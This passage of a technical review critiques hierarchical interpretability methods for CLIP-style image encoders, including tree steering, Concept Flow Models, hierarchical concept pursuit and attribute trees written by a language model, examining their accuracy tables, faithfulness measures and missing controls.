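| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.85 | 94.6% → 73.2% | 95.8% → 85.8% |
| FLAVA | 0.73 | 89.0% → 68.8% | 92.3% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP at 224 pixels | 0.72 | 91.4% → 72.3% | 93.1% → 83.7% |

The paper's conclusion describes this as "only moderate loss" of zero-shot accuracy, which is generous for the text results. Covering 15% of the distance to the target raises CLIP's error rate fivefold, from 5.4% to 26.8%. In the appendix, "moderate" refers to accuracy with image centroids, which falls by 9 to 14 points. Even with centroids, CLIP makes more than three times as many errors as before.

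Text accuracy probably suffers more because the added network learns only from images. Text vectors lie in a different region of the space, so the network has to extrapolate when it moves them. The search for the best weights also used accuracy with image centroids as a criterion, but not accuracy with text.

For each of the three encoders, some runs made the match to the target worse, which the averages don't show. If no run had ended further from the target than it started, every remaining distance would lie between 0 and 1, and the variance could not exceed m(1 − m), where m is the mean. For CLIP this limit is 0.13, but the reported variance is 0.28. The variances for ALIGN and FLAVA also exceed their limits.

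The results look even worse by tree edit distance, with the trees ending up further from their targets on average than they started. Swapping two leaves takes at most two renamings, and two binary trees over ten classes have 38 nodes in total, so the starting distance was at most 2/38, or about 0.053. After the transformation, the average distance to the target was between 0.072 and 0.102, presumably because other classes had moved as well. Schwalbe and colleagues do report that swapping automobile and frog succeeded completely with CLIP.

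The target distances may be part of the problem. Suppose the original tree has cat next to dog and far from truck, and the altered tree swaps dog and truck. The table applies the formula to invented distances, with each step in the tree counted as 0.05.

| Two pictures of | Original distance | Distance between centroids | Steps in altered tree | Target distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and cat | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
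| cat and dog | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.80 |
| cat and truck | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 |

The altered tree only requires truck to be the class nearest to cat, but the formula places pictures of trucks nearer to a cat than other cats are. This happens because averaging removes the scatter within each class. A cat and a truck are only 0.30 further apart than two cats, yet the formula subtracts the full centroid distance of 0.40 twice. The problem would disappear if the classes were more compact. Whether it occurs in the real encoders depends on their distances, which one could check before running UMAP.

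Schwalbe and colleagues take the loss of accuracy as a sign that making the model fit a tree competes with telling classes apart. To support that, they would need to run the method with the encoder's own, unaltered tree as the target. If accuracy fell about as much, the method would be the cause, rather than the new hierarchy.

They also steered image vectors towards two more useful targets. The first was the tree from the same encoder's text vectors. FLAVA came very close to it, with a remaining distance of 0.13, while SigLIP made no progress (1.06). The second was a set of three trees from SUMO, the human-made ontology, for which the remaining distance was between 0.71 and 0.89. Accuracy with text vectors fell by 16 to 23 points across these two tasks.

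After such a change, the extracted tree describes the moved vectors. In the swap test, the text accuracies of the old and new CLIP models differ by 21 percentage points, so the models must give different answers on at least 21% of the pictures. A tree that matches SUMO after the change is also no evidence that the encoder had learned SUMO's categories, because the same procedure can be used just as easily to target a tree with frog and automobile exchanged. The new tree might still describe the new model well, but Schwalbe and colleagues don't report the accuracy of hard traversal after the transformation.

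### Giving each node its own phrases

Another approach is to keep the encoder's vectors and train a new classifier on them with a built-in tree. Wang and Paschke designed Concept Flow Models to improve on concept bottleneck models, which score a picture on a list of short phrases, such as "pointed ears", and compute the class from those scores alone. With CLIP, the score for a phrase is the similarity between its text vector and the picture's vector.

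The phrases are supposed to explain the prediction, but training can get around them. If phrase j has vector c_j and weight w_j, the score of a class for picture x is

Σ w_j (x·c_j) = x·(Σ w_j c_j)

The classifier therefore compares the picture with a single vector, which training can build by mixing the phrase vectors in any proportion. The version of CLIP used here has 512 dimensions, so 512 sufficiently different phrases can produce any vector, whatever the phrases mean. Wang and Paschke call this information leakage. In their tests, a flat model with 64 phrases made of random dictionary words reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

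Concept Flow Models predict by soft inference over a class tree and give each inner node its own small set of phrases. A language model proposes phrases for every class, and the researchers discard those that contain a class name or nearly duplicate another phrase. A sparse regression then selects the most useful phrases for each node.

The table compares this tree with LaBo, an earlier flat model that draws on the same candidate phrases, and with an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's vectors. Within each row, the tree and the flat models have the same total number of phrases.

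| Dataset | Linear classifier | Flat, real phrases | Tree, real phrases | Flat, random phrases | Tree, random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.59% | 90.93% | 91.59% | 89.20% | 76.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.53% | 70.98% | 72.29% | 68.50% | 62.00% |
| UCF-101 | 95.00% | 84.62% | 84.60% | 79.15% | 72.76% |
| CUB-200 | 71.68% | 65.13% | 65.68% | 52.23% | 47.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 75.25% | 69.86% | 70.79% | 68.78% | 64.89% |
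| ImageNet | 73.03% | 72.86% | 72.88% | 72.82% | 69.61% |

The tree loses no accuracy compared with the flat phrase model. Both score 3 to 10 points lower than the linear classifier, except on ImageNet, where there are more phrases (1,000) than dimensions.

The tree loses much more accuracy than the flat model when random phrases replace the real ones, and Wang and Paschke conclude that the tree relies more on the phrases' meaning. It does, but mostly because each node has few phrases. On CIFAR-10, four nodes share 60 phrases, or about 15 each. With 16 random phrases at every node, the tree scored 76%, while a flat model with only 16 random phrases in total scored 72% in one experiment and 77% in another. Limiting a flat model to a short list would therefore make it rely on meaning to a similar degree. On ImageNet, each node has about 200 phrases, and the tree loses only three points when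 meaningless phrases replace them. Predicting a class there uses 339 phrases on average, which is too many for anyone to read.

The phrases along a path can have little to do with the image, even when the prediction is correct. For a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, the model predicted the correct class with 98.8% probability, but one of the top phrases at the first node was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean". The branch probabilities can be more informative than the phrases. In a misclassified TinyImageNet example, the second decision was split 69% to 31%, while every decision in the three correct examples was above 98%. A user could see which decision was uncertain, even though phrases such as "tactical utility belt" had nothing to do with the image.

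In this design, the new classifier uses the branch probabilities to calculate its answer, so they are a faithful account of how it reaches that answer. CLIP's direct prediction uses neither the phrases nor the trained weights, so the probabilities don't explain it. Wang and Paschke don't claim that they do, and don't report how often the new classifier agrees with CLIP's direct prediction.

### Searching for concepts down a given hierarchy

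Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, take the hierarchy from outside the model. For ImageNet they use WordNet, and for CIFAR-100 a taxonomy written by a language model. Each leaf gets the average CLIP vector of its pictures, and each inner node gets the average of its children. The method then describes a picture by the differences between neighbouring levels:

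cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Each difference stands for whatever distinguishes a child from its parent. The method searches for the differences that best rebuild the picture's vector, going down one level at a time:

1. Among the children of the current node, find those whose difference vectors point most nearly along the part of the picture's vector that is still unexplained.
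2. Add each of these to the path and recompute all the coefficients so that the path fits the picture as closely as possible.
3. Keep the partial paths that leave the least unexplained, up to 32 of them on ImageNet, and repeat.

A linear classifier trained on the resulting coefficients predicts the class. Nguyen and colleagues compare the method with flat baselines, including a concept bottleneck model and a similar search without the hierarchy. They call its accuracy competitive when training data is plentiful. With few pictures per class on ImageNet, it was more accurate than all the interpretable baselines. It also found more of the correct path on all three datasets they tested, but this measures agreement with the given hierarchy, not with anything CLIP does by itself.

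Keeping many paths open lets the search recover from an early mistake, which hard traversal cannot do. But the wider the search, the more it resembles a comparison of all the leaves, and the less the shape of the tree matters. A path that reaches a leaf also includes a difference vector that belongs to one class alone, so the explanation contains the answer.

For the search to work well, the vectors of a node's descendants should lie inside a narrow cone around the node's own vector, and the cones of siblings shouldn't overlap. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's should also be at right angles to the parent's, so that adding detail doesn't disturb the broader meaning. Nguyen and colleagues checked CLIP's ImageNet vectors and found that most branches were compact and well separated, and that the differences were close to perpendicular to the parents, unlike those for random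 pairs of nodes.

The second result follows largely from how they compute the parents. If a parent m is the mean of two children u and v, then

(u − m)·m = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/4

This is zero whenever the children's vectors have the same length, even if they stand for frog and truck. With more than two children, the products need not all be zero, but their average always is. Comparing the real pairs with random pairs of nodes doesn't remove this effect. The shuffled hierarchy described earlier would be a better control, and its differences would probably also be close to perpendicular. The cone test could show something real about CLIP, but it needs the same control, since averaging also places a parent near its own descendants.

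Nguyen and colleagues can also describe a difference vector in words. They find the ten closest phrases in CLIP's text space and ask GPT-5 to summarize them. For the step from bear to polar bear, GPT-5 wrote "thick matte white fur blending with snow". The ten phrases included "white cue ball" and "white coat with lemon markings", and none mentioned snow. The prompt named both animals, so GPT-5 could have drawn the description from its training data on polar bears. The phrases suggest that the vector mostly encodes whiteness.

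### Trees written by a language model

An older method has a language model write the tree, then trains the vision model on it. Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, apply this to ordinary image classifiers. Each of their trees describes a single class, unlike the others in this section. The root might be "dog", with attributes such as a furry tail below it.

For each attribute, the method collects 5 to 30 pictures from a search engine or an image generator and passes them through the classifier to get feature vectors. It then finds the attribute nearest to each training picture of the class. It deletes attributes that are rarely the nearest, and the language model adds detail below those that are nearest most often. The tree is ready after five rounds. To explain a new picture, the method takes the class the classifier predicts and shows the attributes in that class's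 tree whose pictures lie closest to the new one.

The tree therefore never influences the prediction and can list only attributes of the predicted class. When a network mistook a white shark for a killer whale, the explanation listed "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which the shark doesn't. This can be a helpful hint about the mistake, but the network may not have used either attribute.

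Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by the average distance between test pictures and the nodes of the tree. For a picture with feature vector q, the distance to a node is the smallest value, over the node's pictures p, of

−log(1 + 1/‖q − p‖²)

Lower values mean the vectors are closer. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, refining the trees lowered the average from −0.82 to −1.33. However, the paper notes that refinement explicitly minimises this measure. Deleting rarely visited attributes tends to remove distant nodes, which lowers the average without changing the network. A tree cut down to its closest attribute would score best. The measure shows that the attribute pictures resemble the test pictures in the network's features, but it doesn't test whether the attributes affect the prediction.

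Yang and Wang then fine-tune the network for 50 epochs with an added loss that draws together pictures whose explanations share attributes. They recompute the explanations every ten epochs. The table gives the results for ResNet18, with the neural-backed decision tree for comparison.

| Dataset | Original network | Neural-backed decision tree | Network trained on attribute trees |
|---|---|---|---|
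| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 95.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 77.33% |
| ImageNet | 69.76% | 65.27% | 70.28% |

The gains over the original network are small, and the table doesn't include a network fine-tuned the same way without the trees. The comparison with the neural-backed decision tree is also uneven, because that model has to reach its answer through the tree, while in Yang and Wang's method, as they acknowledge, the neural network makes the decisions.

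Fine-tuning also made the explanations more similar to trees written by people. But the fine-tuned network is a new model that still produces its explanations after the prediction, so they need the same testing as before. One test would be to edit the fins out of a picture and check whether the score for "killer whale" falls more than it does after an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture.
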